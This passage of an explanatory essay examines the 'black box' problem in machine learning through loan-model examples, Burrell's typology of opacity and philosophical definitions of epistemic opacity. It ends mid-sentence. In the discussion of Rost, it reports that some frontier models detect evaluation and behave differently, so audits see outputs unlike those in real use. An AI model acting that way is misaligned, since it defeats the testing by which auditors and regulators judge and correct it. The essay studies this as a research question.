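# The black box problem in machine learning: one problem or many, and whether the name fits

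## What does it mean to call a machine-learning system a black box?

A black box is a system that someone knows only by what goes into it and what comes out. In machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, people use the term for systems whose outputs they cannot explain. A bank may know that its software turned down a loan application, and that the software has a good record of predicting who repays, but be unable to tell the applicant what in the application led to the decision. Lawyers and philosophers of science both treat this as a problem, though it is not obvious that they mean the same one.

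### History of the term

The phrase comes from the Second World War, but accounts of its source differ. Harvard Design Magazine's *black box* traces it to the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, where black boxes were primitive computers that guided night raids. Other accounts trace it to the radar laboratory at MIT, which housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. The phrase passed from electronic engineers to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* describes how cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s applied it to one field after another, including digital representations of the human brain.

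*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) devotes a chapter to the black box. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Some cases were literal, as when someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the same situation arose everywhere, even when a child learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch mechanism. His method was to keep a log of input and output states. For a box that had fallen from a flying saucer, the log might show that at 11.18 the experimenter did nothing and the box hummed at 240 cycles per second, and that at 11.19 he pushed a switch and the note rose to 480. Ashby held that the experimenter can learn whatever can be obtained by re-coding this log, and nothing more.

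In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) gave this idea a mathematical form. His theory represents a system only by its stimuli and reactions, so it applies equally to physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called the theory superficial because it ignores the structure of the box, and he built it to find out what this approach can and cannot do. Software testers adopted the same approach for practical reasons. In black-box testing, they check a program's outputs against its specification without reading the code, even though the code is often available.

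People can also be ignorant of what is inside something because it has succeeded. Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, describes a computer scientist in Paris in 1985 who displays the DNA double helix on an Eclipse minicomputer and takes both for granted. In 1951 laboratories were still disputing the shape of DNA, and in 1980 the Eclipse was a prototype that engineers could not get to run reliably. Once the dispute was settled and the machine worked, only input and output mattered to users. Latour calls this process blackboxing. There is nothing sinister in it, because users have no reason to look inside and can consult a textbook or manual if one arises.

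In *The Black Box Society*, a book about finance and internet companies, the law professor Pasquale (2015) uses "black box" in two senses. One is a recording device, like those in aircraft; the other is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. They are an odd pairing, since a flight recorder is there for investigators to open later. Pasquale argues that people now live with both, because companies record what people do and then use the records in ways those people cannot inspect. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the lender's supplier calculated it. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". It is remediable because, when firms lock information away, legally bind their staff to silence, or answer a request with 30 million pages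 of documents, somebody knows the answer or could find it, and a court or legislature could make them disclose it.

By the time commentators applied the phrase "black box" to algorithms, it could mean a method of study, a convenience or an accusation. The Hedgehog Review's *Part One* notes how often writing on algorithms returns to "opening the black box", and asks how the metaphor affects people's thinking before they have looked at any particular system. The question is worth asking about machine learning, because nothing may be hidden from the system's owner. A lender, for example, can print out every number in its own model. The easiest way to see why that might not help is to build a model.

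### How a model is made

Take an invented lender that decides on loans from three features, meaning properties of a case that the system receives as input: the applicant's yearly income, existing debt (both in tens of thousands of dollars) and the number of missed payments in the past two years. The simplest useful model, or trained function from inputs to outputs, multiplies each feature by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

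score = 1.0 × income − 0.5 × debt − 1.5 × missed payments

The lender approves any application that scores 1 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has missed two payments scores 4 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the lender refuses. The calculation shows why. Each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 1.5 points, so with one fewer this applicant would have scored 2.

Training sets the weights, including the 1.5, from records of past loans whose outcome the lender already knows, so nobody at the lender chooses them. Suppose that partway through training the weights are 0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and −1.5 for missed payments, and the next record is for a borrower with an income of $30,000, debts of $20,000 and no missed payments, who repaid in full. The score is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0 = 0.5, so the model would wrongly refuse the loan. A simple correction rule adds one tenth of each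 feature to its weight. The income weight rises to 0.8 and the debt weight to −0.3, while the weight on missed payments doesn't change because that feature was zero. The same borrower now scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 and passes. Debt also counts for less in everyone else's application, at least until the next correction. When the model would have approved a borrower who then defaulted, the rule subtracts one tenth of each feature instead. After many such records, the lender stops training and keeps the weights it has.

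Neural networks, the kind of model behind most present-day talk of black boxes, put at least one hidden layer between the features and the score. Each unit in that layer calculates its own weighted sum of the features, and here it passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero if it is not. A second set of weights combines the units:

unit A = income − debt − missed payments, or 0 if that is negative

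unit B = −0.5 × income + debt + missed payments, or 0 if that is negative

score = 1.5 × unit A − 1.0 × unit B

For the applicant with $40,000 and two missed payments, both units come to 1 and the score is again 0.5. An outsider who kept Ashby's log and had only this entry in it could not tell the two systems apart. They part company when the record changes:

| Applicant | Gain from one missed payment fewer: weighted sum | Gain from one missed payment fewer: hidden layer |
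|---|---|---|
| Earns $40,000, owes $10,000, missed two | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Earns $40,000, owes $10,000, missed one | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Earns $20,000, owes $20,000, missed one | 1.5 | 1.0 |

How much a missed payment counts now depends on the rest of the application. The units also have no names. Someone might call unit A "financial slack", but that is a guess, because training set the numbers without giving them meanings. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, lists among the common properties of such networks their reliance on weights with no defined meaning and on internal quantities that do not directly track the inputs.

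The example has eight weights, so a patient reader can work through all of it by hand. Older customer-risk models and spam filters had hundreds or thousands. Large language models, the networks that produce text, have tens or hundreds of billions, according to Søgaard's 2024 figures. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take more than three thousand years and give the reader only a list of numbers.

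Training at that size works as in the loan example, with more arithmetic. Software measures the error on a small batch of examples, works out which slight change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch, often going through the data several times. Søgaard points out that the outcome is often extremely sensitive to the order of the examples. So engineers may have little idea why a given weight ended up with the value it has, even though they wrote the training procedure and know exactly how it works.

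### Opacity, transparency, interpretability and explanation

Opacity is a person's lack of knowledge or understanding of how a system works or why it gave an output. It therefore depends on the person, so the same loan model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer. Transparency is the opposite, and it too depends on the person and the purpose. Writers who call a model transparent without saying for whom usually mean something like a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions that software has learned from data. In Søgaard's example, which sorts product reviews, a review is positive if it contains "good", or if it contains "bad" with "not" in front of it. Almost anyone can follow that, so not saying for whom it is transparent does little harm.

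Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs, though authors disagree on a more exact definition. An explanation is an answer, in terms its recipient can follow, to a question about how a system works or why it gave a particular output. The first loan model can be explained directly from its weights, which show that two missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 3 points. Large networks usually cannot be read this way, so developers turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output after training.

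Two kinds of post-hoc explanation are very common. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an input, such as the regions of an X-ray, by how strongly each one affects the output. A local approximation fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case. For the refused applicant above, it would give weights of 2.0 for income and −2.5 each for debt and missed payments. These weights hold for small changes to that application but not for the applicant who earns $20,000.

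### The usual case for a black box problem

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, gives a version of the usual legal argument for why black boxes matter outside engineering. Stable government needs legitimacy, the widespread belief that those who hold power use it rightfully. If the reasoning behind an automated decision cannot be understood, the public cannot judge whether the decision was fair or hold anyone to account for it. Abiri says that people often cannot learn what drove a particular decision, and that they cannot see the general rules the system applies to everybody. According to a 2020 report on AI in United States federal agencies, which he quotes, officials who deny someone a benefit must generally explain why, but many of the more advanced AI tools are not fully explainable.

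Arguments of this kind seldom come with every step written out. Reconstructed, the case rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can see how the system decides.
2. Accurate systems have to be like this.
3. Responsible use of a system requires an explanation of its decisions.
4. Human decision-makers can give such an explanation.

The conclusion is that a society which hands important decisions to accurate machine-learning systems gives up something it needs and used to have. Abiri comes close to the first and third premises, though he does not present the argument in this form. He also leans towards the second when he attributes opacity to the inherent complexity of AI systems, since that complexity would hardly be inherent if a simple model worked as well.

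The argument needs all four claims. If accurate systems could be simple, the lender could easily fix the problem by dropping the hidden layer and going back to the weighted sum. If responsible use did not require an explanation, a lender with a good record of predictions might owe the applicant nothing further. If loan officers cannot really say why they refused someone, replacing them with software loses less than it seems to, even if the software has other faults.

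The "nobody" in the opening claim covers people in very different positions. The applicant cannot see how the system decides because the lender keeps the weights secret. A loan officer with the weights on screen may not know how to read them. An engineer can read them but, with a hundred billion of them, may still not understand how the system decides. The researcher Jenna Burrell named each of these three situations in 2016.

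## What three kinds of opacity did Burrell distinguish?

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, looked at software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detectors, search engines and credit scores. She read the computer-science literature and what companies publish about their own practice, and she ran and altered the code of two small models. She argues that when people complain that an algorithm is opaque, they may mean any of three obstacles, and removing one can leave the others in place. Her labels for them are long, so the table uses short names.

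| Form | Source | Who cannot follow the system | Remedies Burrell discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy opacity | A company or state deliberately conceals how its system works | Outsiders, sometimes including regulators | Disclosure, open-source software, a confidential auditor |
| Expertise opacity | Reading and writing code is a specialist skill | Most of the public, even after disclosure | Wider technical education, journalists who can examine algorithms |
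| Scale opacity | High-dimensional optimisation does not match human reasoning | Potentially everyone, including the engineers | Fewer features, no machine learning in some critical areas, tests of the outputs |

"High-dimensional optimisation" is the training process from the loan example with far more features and weights.

### Secrecy

Companies that conceal a model are often protecting it from competitors. Burrell adds that people try to game any system that ranks or filters them. Suppose the lender in the loan example published its weights. The refused applicant, who owes $10,000, could move that debt into a relative's name and apply again. The score would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 and the lender would approve the loan, although the applicant would be no more likely to repay. Spam filters face the same problem. Full publication is therefore a poor remedy for some systems, and Burrell cites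 Pasquale's suggestion that an independent auditor inspect the system on the public's behalf and keep the details confidential.

Pasquale names three ways in which firms keep people out: "real" secrecy, such as locks and passwords; legal secrecy, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal customers' balances; and obfuscation, or burying the answer in documents once secrecy has failed. He defines opacity, the result of all three, as "remediable incomprehensibility", and the word "remediable" matters to his politics. He quotes Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, who called today's markets "unredeemably opaque" and thought regulators could never get more than a glimpse inside them. If Greenspan is right, regulators can do little. Pasquale asks whether financiers keep their dealings obscure on purpose to avoid regulation, which would make regulators' ignorance a poor argument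 for leaving them alone.

He does not think disclosure always works. When governments required plain-language documents, financiers responded with more complex transactions, which prevented understanding about as well as secrecy had. He argues that regulators should limit complexity wherever it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He therefore treats even complexity as something people chose and could undo.

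Pasquale defines opacity as incomprehensibility that can be remedied. This is plausible for an investment prospectus that refers to other documents, which refer to others again, but less plausible for a large neural network. If the engineers who trained the network cannot follow it, and no court order would help them, then its incomprehensibility cannot be remedied and it would not count as opaque on Pasquale's definition, though Burrell's typology covers this case.

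Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers the American sentencing tool COMPAS as an example of opacity caused entirely by secrecy. This statistical model estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from criminal history and demographic proxies, and its vendor treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep using the tool but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from making it the determining factor in a sentence. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess how the model produces its estimates if they had access, so forced disclosure would resolve the opacity.

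That seems right about a trained reviewer. But even in this fairly simple example, disclosing the formula would not be enough for the defendant, who has the most at stake and would still need the training or help from someone who had it.

### Expertise

Programmers learn to write code that other programmers can read, but most people still cannot read it. Burrell calls this obstacle technical illiteracy. The remedies she discusses are educational: schools and universities could teach more people how computation works, and journalists could learn to investigate algorithms as some already investigate company accounts.

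Giving the public a technical education would take years, and it would not help somebody whose loan application failed last week. Most people cannot read a contract properly either, so they pay a lawyer. The applicant may likewise need an expert on their side, which is cheaper to arrange than educating the public. Burrell's point still holds, because a regulator who orders disclosure without providing such help has done little for the applicant.

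It is harder to say where a lack of expertise stops being the problem. The loan officer could learn to read the weighted sum in an afternoon. With some training, the officer could also reproduce any score from the model with the hidden layer by hand, but still couldn't say what unit A means. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a related objection to the word "illiteracy". Some people have the skill to understand how a model works but can't do so in practice, because it has more nodes, connections and weights than anyone has the time or memory to examine.

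### Scale, and the digit recogniser

Large programs were hard to follow long before machine learning became common. Eurozine recounts a conversation between two computer scientists that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published in 1987. The moderating editor remarked that complex operations were often impenetrable even to the programmers who had written them, and that people then fell back on the "black box" model and looked only at results. Burrell accepts that big systems with many authors and parts have this problem, but she wants to isolate a different one that arises in machine learning. The code may be short and clear, and a person may be able to make sense of the data, but training combines them into a model that is hard to understand.

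Her first demonstration is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is 8 pixels by 8, so the features are 64 brightness values. The network's 25 hidden nodes do the same job as units A and B in the loan example, and a final layer turns their results into a guess at the digit.

A node has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can be laid out as an 8 by 8 picture that shows which parts of the image affect it most. Burrell found that the 25 pictures were patches of light and dark that matched no stroke a human writer makes. A person telling digits apart would probably look for strokes, such as the bar across the top of a 7 or the closed loop at the bottom of a 6. If the network divided up the task in a similar way, some of the pictures should look like bars and loops.

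She then trained the network again on the same data and got different weights, partly because the order of hidden nodes is arbitrary. Swapping units A and B in the loan network, along with their weights, leaves every score unchanged. With 25 nodes, more than 10²⁵ orders give identical outputs. Training also usually starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different set of partial sums that works about as well. Someone who had worked out what node 7 contributes in the first network would have to start again with the second.

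This example shows that a network can recognise things accurately without using the parts people would have chosen, and that a node's weights depend partly on chance in the training run. It doesn't show that the network has no intelligible description, because Burrell inspected the weights by eye and a better method might still find a pattern that nobody recognises that way. But looking at the weights is a fair test of what people can learn by reading them.

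### The spam filter

For her second demonstration Burrell used a spam filter with no hidden layer. Its vocabulary is a list of 1,899 words, and its score has the same form as the first loan model:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

Each x is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight learned for that word in training. If the score is above a threshold, the email counts as spam. Word order and repetition do not affect the score.

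The word "our" has a weight of about 0.5, and "click" has a slightly lower one. Both make some sense, since "our" could come from a company with something to sell and "click" pushes the reader to act. "Nigeria" is more surprising because it has less than half the weight of "our". Anyone who used email in those years knew the Nigerian scam, in which a stranger needs help to move a fortune out of the country and offers a share of it, so the country's name should be a strong sign of spam.

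Burrell ran an email of this sort through the filter, which classified it as spam. When she removed the mentions of money and the word "please", it passed. A human reader recognizes the scam by its story of a stranger with a fortune who asks for help. The filter adds up scores for individual words, and without those few words the total was too low for the email to be classified as spam.

Burrell infers that a person who reads the list of weights can easily form a satisfying account of what the filter is doing, but that account may be wrong. Suppose that "bank" and "transfer" always appear together in the training emails. Weights of 0.4 for "bank" and 0 for "transfer" then give every one of those emails the same score as weights of 0.2 for each. Someone reading the first pair of weights would conclude that "bank" is suspicious and "transfer" harmless, while someone reading the second would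 conclude that both are mildly suspicious. The training data don't favor either conclusion, although the two filters would score a new email differently if it contained only "transfer". Real words seldom appear together so consistently, but many come close. "Nigeria" may have a modest weight because the words around it in scam emails already raise the score.

The weights of a linear model are a complete and exact account of how it calculates a score, so one could object to Burrell's suggestion that reading them might give the wrong answer. The objection is right about the calculation. The weights correctly show which words put an email over the threshold, and Burrell's own experiment depends on this, because she could change the verdict by removing a few words. A refused loan applicant might be very glad to have this kind of explanation. However, the weights don't show why a word has the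 weight it has, or whether the reader's story about salesmen describes anything in the data. Burrell's conclusion holds for those questions, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can explain the filter's decisions.

Burrell also points out that some important questions, such as whether a model discriminates, can be answered without knowing why it makes its decisions. An auditor could take 1,000 past borrowers from each of two districts, all of whom repaid in full, and run their old applications through the lender's model. If the model would refuse 300 from one district and 100 from the other, the auditor would know, without examining the model's weights, that good borrowers in the first district face three times the risk of refusal. The figures would not show which feature causes the gap, which the lender would want to know before trying to close it. The auditor also needs the records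 and permission to run the model, and a secretive lender can refuse both.

### Is the obstacle scale, or the mismatch with human meaning?

The spam filter is an awkward example for the typology. Burrell uses it to illustrate an opacity that even experts are supposed to be unable to overcome, but it is a linear model, and most people consider linear models transparent. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, describe a "received view" in research on explainable AI that neural networks are black boxes, while linear models, decision trees and sets of rules are easy to understand. But Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, report that the essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* criticises the assumption that linear models are inherently interpretable and deep networks are not.

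Burrell's two models are nearly the same size. With one output for each of the ten digits, the recogniser has 1,850 weights, of which 64 × 25 go into the hidden layer and 25 × 10 come out. The spam filter has 1,899. If the number of weights determined how opaque a model is, the filter would be very slightly more opaque than the recogniser.

Size doesn't explain what is puzzling about the filter either. A short email might contain 60 words from the list, and anybody could add up their weights. With a vocabulary of only 20 words, the sum would be trivial, but it would be no clearer why "our" should count for more than "Nigeria". A payroll ledger with 100,000 lines is far bigger than either model and would be tedious to read, but each line would be easy to understand because it records who received how much.

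So the third form contains two obstacles. One is quantity, where every part makes sense but there are too many of them. The other is a mismatch between what training produces and the concepts people reason with, which can occur even in a model small enough to print on a page. Burrell's definition includes both high dimensionality and human styles of interpreting meaning, but her label mentions only scale. Her demonstrations are mostly evidence of mismatch. A language model with a hundred billion weights is better evidence of quantity, though it presents both obstacles and it is difficult to tell how much each contributes.

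Later authors have tended to pick one or the other. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine, renames the third form "opacity as cognitive mismatch" and uses the word "opacity" only for that form. His name suits the spam filter better than Burrell's does. The drawback of his narrower usage is that a merely secret model no longer counts as opaque, which is roughly the reverse of Pasquale's definition. Two people who each followed one of these definitions could agree that opacity is a serious problem while referring to entirely different cases.

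*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes the same two obstacles in different terms. It treats sheer numbers as a limit in practice, and says there will often be opacity in principle as well, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. "In principle" seems too strong for some cases, such as the spam filter, because Burrell understood its patterns well enough to edit an email so that it got through.

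When the problem is quantity, more time, better tools for searching through a model, or fewer features can help. Cutting features helps much less with mismatch, unless the remaining ones mean something to the person reading them. Whether developers could use simpler models without losing accuracy is a separate dispute.

### Three kinds, or three causes?

The applicant never sees the weights, the loan officer sees them but cannot read them, and the engineer can read them but still cannot work out the decision. None of the three knows how the details of an application led to a refusal, though each faces a different obstacle. On this view, Burrell's three kinds of opacity are three causes of the same condition.

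Facchini and Termine treat concealment by the designers, the background knowledge of the person concerned and the complexity of the system as three factors behind a single kind of opacity, which they call access opacity. They add two other kinds that Burrell's list omits. They also say her typology is not detailed enough, because it concentrates on the system's inner workings and leaves out things that people outside computing may need to know, such as the quality of the information a system can learn from data.

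Burrell could accept much of this. She wanted to match problems with remedies, and choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause of the opacity. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether different causes produce different "kinds" of opacity.

Many systems are opaque in more than one of these ways, so the typology does not sort them into separate groups. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* notes that a proprietary system can be technically complex, legally protected as a trade secret and "managerially invisible to outsiders" at the same time. If a lender publishes the weights of its large neural network, it removes the secrecy, but the applicant understands no more than before. The disclosure still helps, because experts can now find out whether anything besides secrecy makes the system hard to understand. A legislator who measured success by the applicant's understanding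 would wrongly conclude that disclosure had done nothing.

When these kinds of opacity overlap, a company can also excuse its secrecy by saying that its model is too complex for anyone to explain, even if the details a customer wants, such as which records the model uses, are only confidential. Burrell's list lets the customer ask for what the company could disclose and leave the rest for later.

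Two recent proposals revise Burrell's list with remedies in mind. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) has only two categories. "Accidental" opacity comes from avoidable conditions, including secrecy, poor documentation and badly designed interfaces, and people should reduce it. "Per se" opacity belongs to models so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow them, and the proposal is to manage it rather than try to eliminate it. This scheme is simpler than Burrell's and perhaps easier to apply in a hospital or a bank. But it groups a company that hides its model with one that wrote a bad manual, and the two cases call for rather different responses. Someone must also decide which opacity is unavoidable, and a firm that sells complex models has an interest in that decision.

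*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three types of opacity in the context of data protection and automated decisions. "Shallow" opacity is a matter of power and is close to Burrell's secrecy. "Standard" opacity comes from the method of processing and overlaps with her third form. "Deep" opacity, which has no counterpart in her typology, concerns what information the data contains and whether conclusions about that information would still hold given new methods or additional data. Publishing all of a model's weights would do little to reduce deep opacity, because the uncertainty is about what someone may later be able to extract. According to the paper, avoiding the standard and deep types would require massive changes in data science, including giving up identifiable data altogether.

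The most serious challenge to Burrell's remedies comes from Rost, who builds on her typology to describe a range of opacity. At one end are trade secrets such as COMPAS, which disclosure can deal with. At the other are recent frontier models that detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Even an auditor with full access to weights and training logs may then see different outputs in a test from those the system gives in use. This undermines Burrell's recommendation to measure the outputs when nobody can read the weights. Her comparison of refusal rates assumes that the lender's model treats an audit application like any other, as a simple weighted sum must. Rost's evidence for a general pattern is thin, because he compared six governance arrangements, made all the ratings alone and offers the result as a hypothesis. Even so, testers now have to check Burrell's assumption.

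## Opaque to whom, and for what purpose?

Burrell classifies cases of opacity by what prevents a person from understanding a system. Philosophers of science had earlier asked who lacks knowledge and what that person would need to know, in work on computer simulations in sciences such as physics and chemistry. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they do raise new problems, partly because no human can follow the calculation that leads from a scientist's equations to the result. Later authors usually cite the paper as 2009, the year it appeared in print.

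### A definition relative to a person and a time

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. ("Epistemically" means only that the matter concerns knowledge.) If R is the set of relevant elements of a process P, then:

P is opaque to X at t if and only if R has at least one member that X does not know at t

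The definition includes an agent because the same model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer. It includes a time because people learn, and what they learn can go out of date when the lender retrains the model.

The word "every" makes the definition strict. The hidden-layer model counts as opaque both to someone who knows seven of its eight weights and to someone who has never seen it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which is closer to ordinary speech and allows partial disclosure to reduce opacity.

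Humphreys leaves "epistemically relevant element" mostly undefined and says that what counts as one depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, his example, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives a definition. An element is, for example, a step between input and output, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output. He also describes the element as known to the agent, which taken literally would make opacity impossible. Presumably he means that the agent could cite it once they knew it. Elements can be numbers, pieces of hardware or even reasons, so two people can give different and equally legitimate explanations of the same refusal.

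In a stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. For example, anyone can read a few of a language model's weights, but nobody can take in all of them. The barrier need not be permanent, despite the word "nature". Humphreys cares about what people can do in practice, and he grants that this opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations. Zednik accordingly reads the impossibility as a practical one that depends on the agent's time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore remove this opacity in some systems.

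*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies the definition to machine-learning models and concludes that they are highly opaque.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't specify how finely to divide a process. For example, a climate simulation can be described as a few large steps, such as calculating the state of the climate at each date. A scientist can know the outcome of every one of these steps, so the simulation is not opaque. The same simulation can also be described as an enormous number of single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant to anything the scientist wants to know, so again the simulation may not be opaque.

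Beisbart rejects the view that the agent's own aims settle which elements are relevant, because it would make opacity arbitrary. No elements would be relevant to an applicant who didn't care about the refusal, so the model would not be opaque to them. The lender could then make its model less opaque by finding customers who didn't care.

Beisbart finds a better repair in 2018 work by Durán and Formanek. They treat the process as a justification of its output and call it opaque when the agent cannot survey all its steps. Beisbart restates the test as whether a person could check the calculation by hand. That suits simulations, where scientists know which equations they want to solve and worry about whether the machine has solved them correctly. It is a poor test for the lender, where nobody doubted the computer's arithmetic and the difficulty was to say what unit A means.

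Beisbart's own proposal handles that case better. He calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. But "humans" here means people in general, so the proposal does little to distinguish an applicant's difficulty from an engineer's. A definition can keep the individual agent and still avoid arbitrariness if relevance depends on what the person has to do, regardless of their interest in it. A regulator, for example, has to find out whether the lender discriminates even if the question doesn't interest them. Zednik takes roughly this approach, with a list of jobs borrowed from computer scientists.

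### Six roles around one loan system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, and uses a loan system as one example. The *creators* own or build the model. The *operator* gives it inputs and receives its outputs. In a bank, this is the clerk who deals with customers. The *executor* makes the decision that the output informs. The paper assigns this role to more senior staff, because they choose the rule (here, that a score of 1 or more passes) and the clerk only communicates the result. The applicant is the *decision-subject*. Past borrowers whose records were used in training are *data-subjects*, and *examiners*, such as regulators or an ombudsman, audit or investigate the system.

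These people want different things. Creators want to improve the system, while a clerk wants to be sure of asking it the right question. Executors want to make good decisions, and an accurate output may not be enough for that. An applicant may want to challenge the refusal or find out how to get a better score next time. Explaining how to get a better score raises the lender's worry about gaming again.

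The last two roles are easier to overlook. Data-subjects may not know that anyone trained a model on their records. If one of them asks the lender to delete a record, a neural network will stay the same until the lender retrains it, whereas a model that decides by looking up similar past cases would change at once. An examiner who investigates last year's refusal needs the explanation that held last year. The lender must either store explanations with decisions or be able to restore the model as it was, which Tomsett and colleagues say could be very costly for systems that keep learning.

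A person's role depends on how they are involved with the system, not on their job title. When a defendant appeals a bail decision, for example, their lawyers may become examiners of the system that the judge consulted. In the paper's medical example, the co-authors disagreed about who the executor was, because the doctor chooses which treatments to offer and is responsible for them, but the patient has the final say.

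### What, why, how and where

To work out what each role needs to know, Zednik uses David Marr's influential 1982 account of how to explain vision and other cognitive abilities. Marr separated three levels of analysis. The computational level covers *what* a system does and *why*, the algorithmic level covers *how* it does it, and the implementational level covers *where* in the physical machinery this happens.

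A what-question asks for the function f that takes the system from its input state to its output state. In the hidden-layer loan model, f takes an income of 4, a debt of 1 and 2 missed payments to a score of 0.5. A why-question concerns a second relation, f′, which is how income, debt and missed payments relate to repayment among borrowers in the real world. Answering it means showing that f corresponds to f′. A how-question asks for the states between input and output, which in this model are the values of units A and B. A where-question asks which physical components hold those values.

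Applied to the lender, the scheme looks like this:

| Role | Person | Main question | An answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Engineer who maintains the model | How, sometimes where | The intermediate categories the model uses, and what happens to the score if the engineer changes them |
| Operator | Clerk who enters applications | What | Which facts to enter and in what units, and which number to pass on |
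| Executor | Manager who sets lending policy | Why | How much risk a score of 0.5 stands for among real borrowers |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why, sometimes where | Which facts about the applicant led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Past borrower | Why, sometimes where | Which personal information the lender used, and in which country it is stored |
| Examiner | Regulator | Why, perhaps how | Whether the model treats something like a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk |

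Zednik points out that the law on personal data varies from country to country, so where-questions, such as where "the cloud" is, may matter a good deal to a borrower as well as to hardware engineers. In his main discussion he says that examiners ask why-questions, but in his conclusion he says that they, like creators, ask how-questions. Both kinds of question seem right for a regulator who finds discrimination and then has to judge whether the lender's proposed repair will remove it.

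His labels do not follow everyday usage. A past borrower who asks "what do you hold on me?" is asking a why-question in his sense, because the answer concerns the borrower's life rather than the system's variables. "Why" also covers two separate tasks. The first is to translate numbers into facts, so that a 2 in the third input becomes two missed payments. The second is to show that the model's pattern holds in the world. The applicant could learn that two missed payments took 3 points off the score in the weighted-sum model, which completes the first task, and still reasonably doubt that people with two missed payments default more often.

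### Three techniques that answer different questions

The scheme helps sort methods for explaining models, since an explanation that answers one person's question may not answer another's.

Heatmaps mostly answer what-questions. One method for making them, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards, sharing out responsibility among the units of each layer until it reaches the input. A simple version works on the loan network. The refused applicant's score of 0.5 consists of 1.5 from unit A and −1.0 from unit B. Dividing each of these among the features in proportion to what they contributed to the unit gives:

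| Feature | Through unit A | Through unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Debt | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Missed payments | −3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |

The totals add up to 0.5. Zednik thinks this kind of detail helps operators find mistakes, because an absurd score is more likely to come from an error in a feature with high responsibility, such as a date of birth in the wrong format, than from a misspelled surname. Creators can use it to find parts of an image that the system could safely ignore. Attackers can also use it to find which small changes to an input will alter the output most.

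A person can also use a heatmap to answer a why-question, if they recognise what it highlights. In a digit recogniser, the highlighted pixels may look like a handwritten 2. Zednik contrasts this with an old, probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. Because it classified its pictures correctly, a description of its inputs and outputs alone would have raised no suspicion, but a heatmap would probably have highlighted the sky.

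Engineers who want to change a system need to know how it works. As an example, Zednik describes a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate realistic pictures, including pictures of churches and their surroundings. The researchers looked for units, or small groups of units, whose activity correlated with a recognisable feature such as trees. Switching those units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without reducing the overall quality of the pictures. They also found units that produced unwanted blotches of texture, and removed the blotches by switching those units off.

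Zednik calls such units feature detectors and sets three conditions for them: they respond reliably to the feature, few or no other units do, and they make a real difference to the output. He notes that "generators" would be more accurate for these networks, where the units produce the feature. Switching units off tests the third condition. In the loan network, setting unit B to zero raises the refused applicant's score from 0.5 to 1.5, enough for approval. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know what unit B does, but the applicant cannot switch it off and would learn more from hearing about the missed payments.

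Feature detectors are of little help when a network spreads the work over many units. Hupkes and colleagues, in another 2018 study that Zednik discusses, faced this problem with networks that read arithmetic from left to right, one symbol at a time. For 5-((2-3)+7) there are at least two ways to proceed:

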